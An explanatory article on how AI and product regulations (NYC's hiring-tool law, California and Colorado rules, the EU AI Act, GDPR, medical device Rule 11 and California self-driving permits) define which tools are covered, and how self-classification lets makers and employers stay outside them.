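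New York City's AI hiring rule covers a tool if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

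In everyday English, a score that a manager regularly consults substantially assists her. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a narrower meaning in its final rules of April 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, lists the three situations in which a tool now counts:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion
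- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

A criterion's weight is a poor measure of its influence on the result. Suppose an employer marks every applicant out of 100 on an interview (40 percent of the total), a résumé score from software (35 percent) and references (25 percent). Interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, and the references vary just as little, but the software's scores run from 20 to 95. The interview can then move an applicant's total by 4 points and the references by 2.5, while the software can move it by about 26. The software effectively decides who ranks highest, but the tool falls outside the rule because the interview has the largest weight.

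It is also unclear whether the phrase "simplified output" covers the text that newer tools produce. A language model can write a paragraph about each applicant instead of giving a score, and a manager who reads that someone "has changed jobs often" may reject him without seeing a number.

Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Two employers can buy the same résumé ranker and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covers them because one tells its managers to give more weight to the interview. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the "predominant role". Bills in the state legislature would close that loophole and let applicants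 sue employers, developers and vendors.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, and ended up with 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit.

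The figures don't show whether the other 95 percent of employers broke the law, because some may not use tools that the law covers. If only covered employers publish audits, a publication rate of about 5 percent could mean that the law covers 5 percent of employers and all of them comply, that it covers half and one in ten of those comply, or that it covers all employers and 95 percent are in violation. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each employer makes its hiring decisions, which neither applicants nor researchers can learn from a website.

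The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the audit on a page that the students missed. It might also have decided that its managers' role takes the tool outside the law, as some employers certainly did. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

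There is also some evidence of real violations. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. An employer could have a financial reason to do this. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit that reveals a disparity could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth much more.

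The published results fit that explanation. Only nine of 386 disparate-impact ratios, which here compare each group with the most successful one, were below the 0.8 warning level. Yet the auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios under 0.8, and it did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants, and the law was only a few months old at the time. But publication was still rare in early November 2024, by which time Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, and audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

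### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he concluded the enforcement was "ineffective".

The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls about the law to the city's 311 complaint line, staff routed three correctly.

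The low number of complaints is unsurprising, since applicants who never learn that software scored them wouldn't know to complain. The 17 potential problems concern companies that had published something, most of which had presumably accepted that the law applied to them, so they are little evidence about employers that published nothing. The department had particular trouble identifying violations by those employers, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

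The department accepted most of the recommendations, including more proactive reviews, which will catch badly prepared audits. But an inspector would need to see an employer's scoring sheets and hiring instructions to discover that it wrongly considers itself exempt.

### How California and Colorado narrowed their wording

Rules on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. Each state began with a broad test of how much a tool must influence a decision to be covered, then narrowed it.

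| Version | Influence a tool needs | Tools that the change dropped |
|---|---|---|
| California, first draft, 2023 | Makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one | |
| California, formal proposal, 2024 | Replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, for example as a key factor | Tools that play a minor part |
| California, final rules, 2025 | Replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Key factors that a qualified person weighs with other information |
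| Colorado, first act, 2024 | Assists a decision and could alter its outcome | |
| Colorado, second act, 2026 | Is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Outputs that could have altered the outcome but did not |
| Colorado, draft rules, October 2026 | Is a substantial factor | Outputs that other factors greatly outweighed |

In 2024, California's privacy agency proposed rules under the state's consumer privacy law that covered a résumé score used as the main factor in a recruiter's decision. Under the final rules, a tool substantially replaces human decision-making only if the business uses its output without "human involvement". According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

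A recruiter who meets those conditions can let the score count for 80 percent of her decision, and the tool will still fall outside California's rules. Her employer doesn't have to tell applicants about the tool or let them opt out. New York City's rules would cover the same tool because the score has the most weight. But California is stricter about what the reviewer does. Its rules still apply if nobody analyses the score or the rest of the application, even if the employer gives the interview a large weight on paper.

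A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's first act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), less than three weeks before the governor signed its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the new act too.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered an AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which meant only that its output had to assist the decision and be "capable of altering" it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output must be more than a minimal factor and must actually affect the outcome. Applying this test requires asking what the employer would have decided without the tool. If the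 software ranked an applicant 200th of 300 and the recruiter would have rejected him anyway, it arguably had no material influence.

The second act is broader in one respect. It covers any technology that computes an output from personal data, even if it infers nothing, so it would cover the résumé ranker with a hand-written formula. But the act would not apply if the employer put the same formula in a spreadsheet that a person has to analyse, because the legislators excluded such spreadsheets unless they use machine learning.

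Smaller edits also removed some systems from the law's scope. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), seems to exclude databases and calculators only if they need human analysis and use no machine learning. The signed act excludes them without those conditions. The draft would also have covered a narrow data-processing task if it contributed to an important decision, while the act requires the task to materially influence the decision.

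Both texts exclude tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion made sense for software that sorted applications into folders, but a language model that summarises a ten-page application has to leave some of it out. If it omits the applicant's best qualification, the reviewer may never look for it.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's attorney general has tried to address the problem of proof that New York City left unresolved. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a "de minimis", or minimal, factor. Under the first, a factor was minimal only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it could be minimal if other factors "played a significantly larger role". If an employer gives a résumé score 20 percent of the weight and an interview 60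 percent, the score would be more than minimal under the first definition but might be minimal under the second.

Under both versions, the department would presume that a score, ranking or recommendation had influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker saw it beforehand (or used it to screen what she saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the second standard, for example, it could show that a reviewer with enough authority and knowledge of the subject had independently analysed other substantial information that supported the same outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the presumption fits most software that screens applicants or ranks résumés.

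According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the department chose the second standard in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed that choice but asked the department to drop the requirement that the outcome be consistent with the output, because it "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reaches the right answer on her own will often agree with a good tool, and her employer will then have to prove that she didn't rely on it.

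Agreement between a reviewer and a tool is weak evidence that the reviewer relied on the tool. Suppose each makes the correct yes-or-no decision 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the reviewer glances at the tool's output and ignores it. A presumption of reliance based on agreement would apply to all those cases.

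A presumption only determines who must produce evidence, but that matters because the employer has nearly all of it. In New York City, an outsider who suspects that managers copy the software's ranking has no way to check. In Colorado, an employer that wants to avoid the law would have a reason to keep records of what its reviewers read and why they decided as they did. The first standard listed one useful kind of proof, a judgment the reviewer recorded before seeing the output.

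The rules were not yet final, and the department accepted comments on them until 26 October. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January. It allows him to clarify what "material influence" means but does not require it. Crenshaw complained that businesses would see the final text only shortly before they had to comply.

### The case for these tests

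A law on automated decisions needs to exempt tools that have little influence on the outcome. Otherwise, an employer would have to notify applicants that it had used a calendar program to schedule their interviews or a search box to find their emails. These tools assist decisions in a loose sense, but applicants would learn nothing from an audit of them. Setting a minimum level of influence excludes them without a long list of exceptions, which would soon be out of date.

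The tests may also encourage employers to use human judgment. If an employer has the same duties whether or not a manager reads the applications, it saves money by skipping that review. Crenshaw makes this argument against Colorado's presumption, which he thinks removes nearly all the incentive for human review.

How well this incentive works depends on what a regulator accepts as review. For 1,000 applications, a recruiter who spends ten minutes on each needs about 167 hours, and one who spends 15 seconds on each needs about four. Both know what the score means, look at the file and have the authority to change the result, so their employers could write identical descriptions of their hiring process. Unless someone checks the time records or how often the recruiters disagree with the software, the 15-second review earns the same exemption as the ten-minute one. Automation bias, the tendency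 to defer to software, makes this problem worse.

Human judgment can be biased too. *Null Compliance* points out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among their human reviewers, so an applicant who avoids an audited tool cannot know whether a human reviewer would be fairer. An exemption for human decisions makes most sense where people decide better than the software, but none of these three laws requires evidence that they do.

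Colorado also gives human review a role separate from the exemption. If a covered tool influenced a rejection, the applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The employer must provide it if that is commercially reasonable. The employer owes this review because Colorado's law applies, whereas California's law does not apply at all if the human reviewer is good enough.

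### Two answers from the European Union

The AI Act follows the first of these approaches. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the résumé ranker stays high-risk even if recruiters can freely override it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider therefore cannot escape the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because high-risk systems must already have human oversight.

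A definition based on what a tool is built to do is easier to apply before the product goes on sale. A provider with 500 customers cannot know how carefully each customer's recruiters will read the applications, but it knows that it built a tool to score people. The definition is somewhat over-inclusive, because the provider would have to test and document the tool even if all 500 customers gave the score little weight.

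The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the word "solely" lets a company avoid the article by having an employee approve the computer's decision.

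The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because the bank could say that its employee had made the decision and SCHUFA could say that it had made none. The bank also could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The ruling placed the duties on SCHUFA, which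 could explain the score.

The EU judgment covers a tool that the California rules might not. If a trained employee at a California lender analyses each score together with the rest of the application, the tool falls outside the state's definition, even if she nearly always follows the score. In the EU, following the score that often would be strong evidence that the lender draws heavily on it.

But whether the judgment applies also depends on how customers use the score. The same score could count as a decision if a bank follows it automatically, but only as information if the bank treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but usually not decisive on their own. To dispute that, an applicant needs to know how the bank makes its decisions, the same kind of information that New York City's job seekers lack. She would not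 need it to show that a credit-scoring system was high-risk under the AI Act, though she might have to argue that the scoring formula was an AI system at all.

### Cars with a driver who must pay attention

California's rules on self-driving cars use an older version of the same test. State law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without "active physical control or monitoring" by a person. Companies that test it on public roads need a permit and must report crashes and times when a driver has to take over. The law excludes driver-assistance systems, such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, that cannot drive without human supervision.

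In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, although 20 other companies had one. It kept an employee behind the wheel of each car and argued that the cars were not autonomous because they needed constant monitoring, like Teslas with the Autopilot assistance system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles replied that Uber was testing autonomous technology, and that such tests were normally done with a person behind the wheel. A week after the launch, the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars.

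Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona, which did not require a testing permit like California's, and obtained a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had done too little to check that its operators were paying attention. A California permit might not have prevented the crash, since it also relies on a human supervisor, but the state would have received reports on how the cars performed.

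Tesla made the argument more successfully. It told the department that its Full Self-Driving software, which steers, brakes and turns on city streets, was driver assistance because the driver must supervise it at all times. The department accepted this, so Tesla did not have to report on customers' use of the software as it would for tests of an autonomous car. In January 2022 the department said it was reconsidering, after federal investigations and videos of dangerous driving. But its main action against Tesla concerned advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers, and Tesla changed its marketing to avoid having its sales licence suspended.

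Tesla's cars still faced some safety scrutiny. Federal law on vehicle defects applies to a car whoever is driving it, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or autonomous systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The agency closed its investigation the following April, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

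Uber's cars and Tesla's differed partly in their stated purpose. Uber was openly developing a car that would need no driver, while Tesla told the department that the version it was releasing would always need one. Regulators separate driver assistance from automated driving using an engineering standard with six levels. A system's level also depends on how the manufacturer designed it to be used, and the manufacturer assigns the level itself.

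## Risk classes that developers assign to their own products

Makers of medical software, toys and many AI systems also decide which risk class their products belong to, much as carmakers choose a level of automation. This self-classification saves regulators a lot of work, and the right class is obvious for most products. But products in the lowest class often need no outside review, so a maker in doubt has a financial reason to choose it.

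Suppose an outside review would cost a start-up €100,000, plus €300,000 in sales lost while waiting for the result. If the start-up sees a 2 percent chance that an authority will ever challenge a lower risk class, the penalty would have to exceed €20 million to make the lower class the more expensive choice. Many companies would classify their products correctly anyway, out of honesty or because their customers ask for certificates.

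### Medical apps in Class I

Until May 2021, most medical devices in the EU came under a 1993 directive with four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of an ordinary Class I product wrote the technical documentation, declared that the product met the requirements, registered with a national authority and applied the CE marking. Makers of products in the higher classes also needed a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products.

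The classification rules suited physical equipment. A powered diagnostic device belonged in Class IIa if, for example, it sent energy into the body or allowed direct diagnosis of a vital process such as breathing. Powered devices that no specific rule covered went into Class I, and the directive treated stand-alone software as a powered device. An app that examined a photograph of a mole sent no energy into the body, so its maker could put it in Class I and certify it, even though the app might tell someone with melanoma that the mole was harmless.

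*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) reviewed all the studies it could find, up to April 2019, that compared an app's assessment of a suspicious lesion with a biopsy, a follow-up examination or an expert's recommendation. It found nine studies of six apps. The studies were small, and clinicians had usually chosen the lesions and taken the photographs, which probably made the apps look better than they would if the public used them. Many images were also too poor for the apps to assess.

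Two of the apps then on sale, SkinVision and skinScan, had CE markings. No study of skinScan had been published, according to a 2020 correction by Freeman and colleagues, who had confused it with an earlier app of the same name. That earlier app, a predecessor of SkinVision, had missed all five melanomas in a test on 15 lesions. SkinVision and its predecessor had been tested in three studies with 267 lesions in total. In one of these, SkinVision flagged 80 percent of the malignant or premalignant lesions and correctly cleared 78 percent of the others. That study included only 35 malignant or premalignant lesions, so the true detection rate could plausibly have been between 63 and 92 percent.

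If 1,000 people used an app with those rates and 30 of them had a dangerous lesion, it would miss six and raise about 213 false alarms. Without the app, more than six might have been missed, since some of the 30 would never have seen a doctor. But a person who was already worried may cancel an appointment after getting a reassuring answer. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the process for awarding the CE marking did not adequately protect the public. A later review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, finds that the evidence does not support phone apps as stand-alone diagnostic tools.

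The apps' makers could apply the directive correctly and still put them in Class I. A notified body would have asked for the clinical evidence and could have refused to certify an app that had none, though it would not have repeated the studies itself.

### Babylon's symptom checker

The British company Babylon Health sold a chatbot that asked users about their symptoms and suggested possible causes and next steps. The chatbot was a Class I device, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, did not assess it before release.

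From 2017, David Watkins, a cancer doctor, posted videos of Babylon's chatbot giving what he considered dangerous advice. In one example, it told a female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea that she might be having a panic attack or have depression, but warned a man with the same symptoms about a possible heart attack. Babylon replied in 2020 that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and complained about fewer than 100 results, of which its own doctors considered 20 to be real errors. Those 20 are less than 1 percent of the tests, but Watkins was looking for failures and Babylon was judging its own product, so neither count is a good estimate of the error rate for ordinary patients.

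In December 2020 the MHRA wrote to Watkins that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". TechCrunch published the letter the following March. By then, patients had been using the chatbot for several years. The regulator could act against an unsafe Class I device, but it had to learn about the problem from someone else, in this case a doctor working in his spare time. Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons, and no public finding ever established how many patients, if any, the chatbot had harmed.

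### Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 took effect in May 2021 and closed this route for most medical software. MedTech Dive reports that the earlier framework, from the 1990s, had raised concerns about safety and insufficient data. Rule 11 in Annex VIII puts software in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

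Since nearly all medical software informs some decision, very little of it is left in Class I. In 2019 EU device authorities published guidance that applied Rule 11 to a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators:

| What the software does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats | III | IIb | IIa |
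| Drives decisions about care | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs decisions about care | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The lowest of the IMDRF's four risk categories covers software that informs decisions about a serious condition and software that drives or informs decisions about a non-serious one. In the EU, a notified body must assess all three kinds. One of the authorities' few examples of Class I software is an app that calculates when a woman is fertile, to help her conceive.

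Under the transition to Rule 11, a maker that had certified its own app before May 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and does not significantly change the app's design or purpose. Legislators extended the transition because many makers were not ready. The extension gives makers a reason to postpone improving an app's algorithm, because a significant change would end the app's grace period.

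An early worry was a shortage of notified bodies. There were 51 by October 2025, according to MedTech Dive, but complaints about cost and delay continued. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM), whose members use software to calculate radiation doses, supports strict rules for devices, but in a position paper it called certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive", particularly for software and for devices that hospitals build for themselves (EANM, 2026). It asked for more capacity at the notified bodies and less burden on small companies.

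A high minimum class also gives developers more reason to keep their products outside the definition of a medical device. When an app could go into Class I, its maker had little to lose by calling it a medical device. Under Rule 11, the same maker can avoid a notified body only by stating an intended purpose outside that definition, such as wellness. A wellness app has fewer obligations than a Class I device, which must at least have technical documentation and a system for reporting incidents.

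### The proposal to revise Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the device rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would rewrite Rule 11 and move some other products, such as reusable surgical instruments, to lower classes. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the main benefit for products moved to a lower class would be that they no longer needed a notified body. The firm notes that Rule 11 has so far caught even most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions.

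A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match the classes more closely to clinical risk and the IMDRF's categories, and to avoid putting software with little effect on patients in high classes. She admitted that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

Lawyers disagree about what the new wording would do. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, says the Commission wants to let more software into Class I, but that it is unclear how far the text would achieve this. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts little change, with almost all medical software remaining in Class IIa or above. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, shares the Commission's aim, but its *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk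 of causing" are too open to interpretation and proposes its own wording.

COCIR's objection matters for safety as well as legal certainty. If the risk class depends on whether software "informs" a decision or "drives" it, a maker can influence the class by choosing which word to use when describing its product. An authority could challenge that choice later, but the product would already be on sale.

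The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text, and the current Rule 11 applies until they do.

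### How a device class determines AI Act duties

A lower device class can also exempt a product from most of the AI Act. Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and product law also requires a third-party conformity assessment. For medical devices, a notified body does this assessment.

A hypothetical app photographs a patient's eczema and uses a trained model to recommend a change of cream. It is in Class IIa today, so a notified body examines it. From August 2028 it will also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, and its maker will have to check the training data for bias, keep logs and design the app for human oversight. If a new Rule 11 put the app in Class I, a notified body would no longer examine it. The app would then fail the second condition of Article 6(1), so the high-risk duties would stop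 applying too, without anyone amending the AI Act.

The AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law and does not change them, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. This makes sense because legislators have already sorted lifts, toys and medical devices by danger, and a separate AI classification would produce conflicts and duplicate work.

But device classes mainly reflect how badly a wrong decision could hurt a patient. The AI Act is also meant to deal with bias and lack of transparency, which can be serious even in a product with a low device class. The eczema app might recognise inflammation much less reliably on dark skin. Each mistake would cause only a few more weeks of itching, which is a reason for a low device class, but most of the mistakes would affect patients with dark skin. Annex III would not help them because it does not include treatment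 advice.

Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk class by choosing a cheaper form of assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. These products still count as high-risk because lawmakers considered them dangerous enough to need either assessment by an outside body or mandatory standards. The draft cites the EU's new toy regulation, which states this explicitly.

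The Digital Omnibus on AI confirms that these manufacturers may still check their own products, provided they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A talking toy could therefore be high-risk and still be sold without any outside body examining its AI. The European Parliament and Council also decided that an assessment required solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not count towards the second condition.

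### Machinery and the move to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Almost none of the Act applies to products under the laws in Section B, which include cars and aircraft. EU institutions are supposed to write similar requirements into those laws instead.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An AI system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near is still classified as high-risk, but the detailed requirements for it will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add these requirements, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators chose that date to avoid a gap, since the AI Act's own rules for AI in products start on the same day. Having one set of rules instead of two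 overlapping ones will make things simpler for manufacturers if the Commission finishes on time.

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour. A manufacturer could argue that a model it froze before sale does not evolve, and so might avoid that assessment. The same argument does not take the model outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which does not require a system to adapt after release.

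Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission's December 2025 proposal would move them to Section B too. *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an overview by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, expects the AI Act to become broadly inapplicable to medical devices as a result. The move would have a wider effect than a new Rule 11 because it would take even class III devices with AI out of the Act's direct requirements, although they would still need a notified body under device law.

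### Why calling software an "optimiser" is not enough

When AI is only one part of a product, the maker must also decide whether that part is a safety component. According to the Commission, it can be one because of the provider's stated purpose or because of what would happen if it failed. Software qualifies by purpose if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger, such as a system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown.

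The Commission's draft uses a household gas boiler to show the difference. A manufacturer adds AI that adjusts combustion to save fuel, and truthfully describes it as an efficiency feature. The software is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. If the AI only learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating, a fault could at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill, so the software is not a safety component.

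The same reasoning covers software that times the closing of lift doors. Its purpose may be to move people efficiently, but it can injure someone. The reasoning also covers software that targets crop spraying to save chemicals but may fail to detect a person in the field. Music recommendations in a connected toy are not a safety component under either test.

The Commission published this draft before the Omnibus was final, but the legislators adopted much the same approach. One difference is that the new Article 6(1b) covers AI whose failure "would endanger" health and safety, while the Commission's draft mostly uses "could". A manufacturer might argue that "would" requires more than a remote possibility, though the draft already excludes merely theoretical dangers.

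The failure test is harder to manipulate than a test of stated purpose. It relies on the product's architecture and an analysis of how the product can fail, which an engineer at a market surveillance authority could check. But the manufacturer does the analysis first, and the authority sees it only on request. In the boiler example, a company that assumes a mechanical valve will always cut off the gas could conclude that a software fault is harmless, and an authority would have to test the valve to prove the company wrong.

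### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The provider of a stand-alone system on the Annex III list can lower its class through the Article 6(3) exemption. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft guidelines:

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
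| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Shows where completed benefit checks departed from earlier ones | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| Prepares for an assessment | Gives an official the legal provisions on a benefit | Recommends a decision on one person's claim |

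A system that meets one condition faces no further test of whether it is dangerous. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but it wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rejects the exemption for a harmless-looking module that belongs to a larger system which influences decisions about individuals.

Under the second condition, a program may flag an error in a finished refusal of benefits, and an official who sees the flag may well reverse the refusal. Yet the Commission says that an "improvement" should not change anyone's rights or legal position. Presumably the program remains exempt because the official makes the change, but the distinction is fine, and a provider could describe many programs that propose new outcomes as ones that only flag errors.

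The third condition allows AI a larger role. The software may compare a finished decision with earlier ones and prompt a person to reconsider it, for example when it finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. The software must explain the discrepancy, and the person must review the case properly before changing the decision.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption under any of the four conditions. Profiling includes evaluating a person's reliability, health or performance at work. Scoring customs shipments by route and contents is not profiling, because the system evaluates goods rather than people. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either, if nobody draws conclusions from the result.

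A system can stay high-risk because it profiles people other than those the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from company policy. This use could meet the third condition, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so it stays high-risk.

This exclusion probably does more than the four conditions to keep dangerous systems in the high-risk class, because most systems that score or rank people profile them. The systems that remain eligible mostly handle documents, but they can still do damage. A program that wrongly marks a medical certificate as a duplicate could deprive an asylum seeker of important evidence, though such a mistake is usually easier to find and correct than a biased score.

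### What an exempt provider must disclose

The exemption requires a written assessment from the provider. The Commission expects the provider to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why it would otherwise be high-risk, name the exemption condition that applies, and explain why it does no profiling. Authorities can request the assessment, but the public cannot.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty because it considered the burden disproportionate for systems that were not high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change in January 2026, partly because it would tempt providers to claim the exemption when they should not. The Parliament and the Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and kept the duty, but shortened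 the form.

They deleted two entries, the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is on sale. The provider still has to name the system, describe its purpose and say which of the four conditions it relies on. A journalist who looks up an exempt hiring tool could therefore learn that it performs "a preparatory task", but not why its provider thinks so. (For systems used in policing, migration and border control, the entries are not public.)

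The shorter form saves providers little work, because they must still write the full explanation for their own files. The summary would have helped authorities choose which systems to investigate. If the database contains 5,000 exempt systems and an authority has time to examine 50, it needs some way to recognise weak claims before it decides which full assessments to request.

A large company that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €60,000, which may be less than it would spend on meeting the high-risk requirements.

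The Omnibus extended the lower limit on fines to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat too large to count as medium-sized. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million. Lower fines for smaller companies are reasonable, since a fixed maximum could ruin them. But when companies classify their own products, lower fines make authorities rely more on the chance of detection and the threat of taking a product off the market.

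### How researchers classified real systems

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no record of how often providers choose the wrong class. Some researchers have tried to classify real systems themselves, which at least shows how many are hard to classify. The best-known attempts come from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, and its research institute.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) examined 106 systems that companies used or planned to use, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* later looked at 628 German AI start-ups. As shares of each full sample, the results were:

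| Sample | High-risk | Not high-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 company systems | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| 628 start-ups | 23% | 66% | 11% |

In the second sample, 147 of the systems that were not high-risk had only disclosure duties. The researchers found no prohibited uses among the start-ups they could classify. They noted that the share of high-risk start-ups was larger than people commonly assume. In 2021 the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk.

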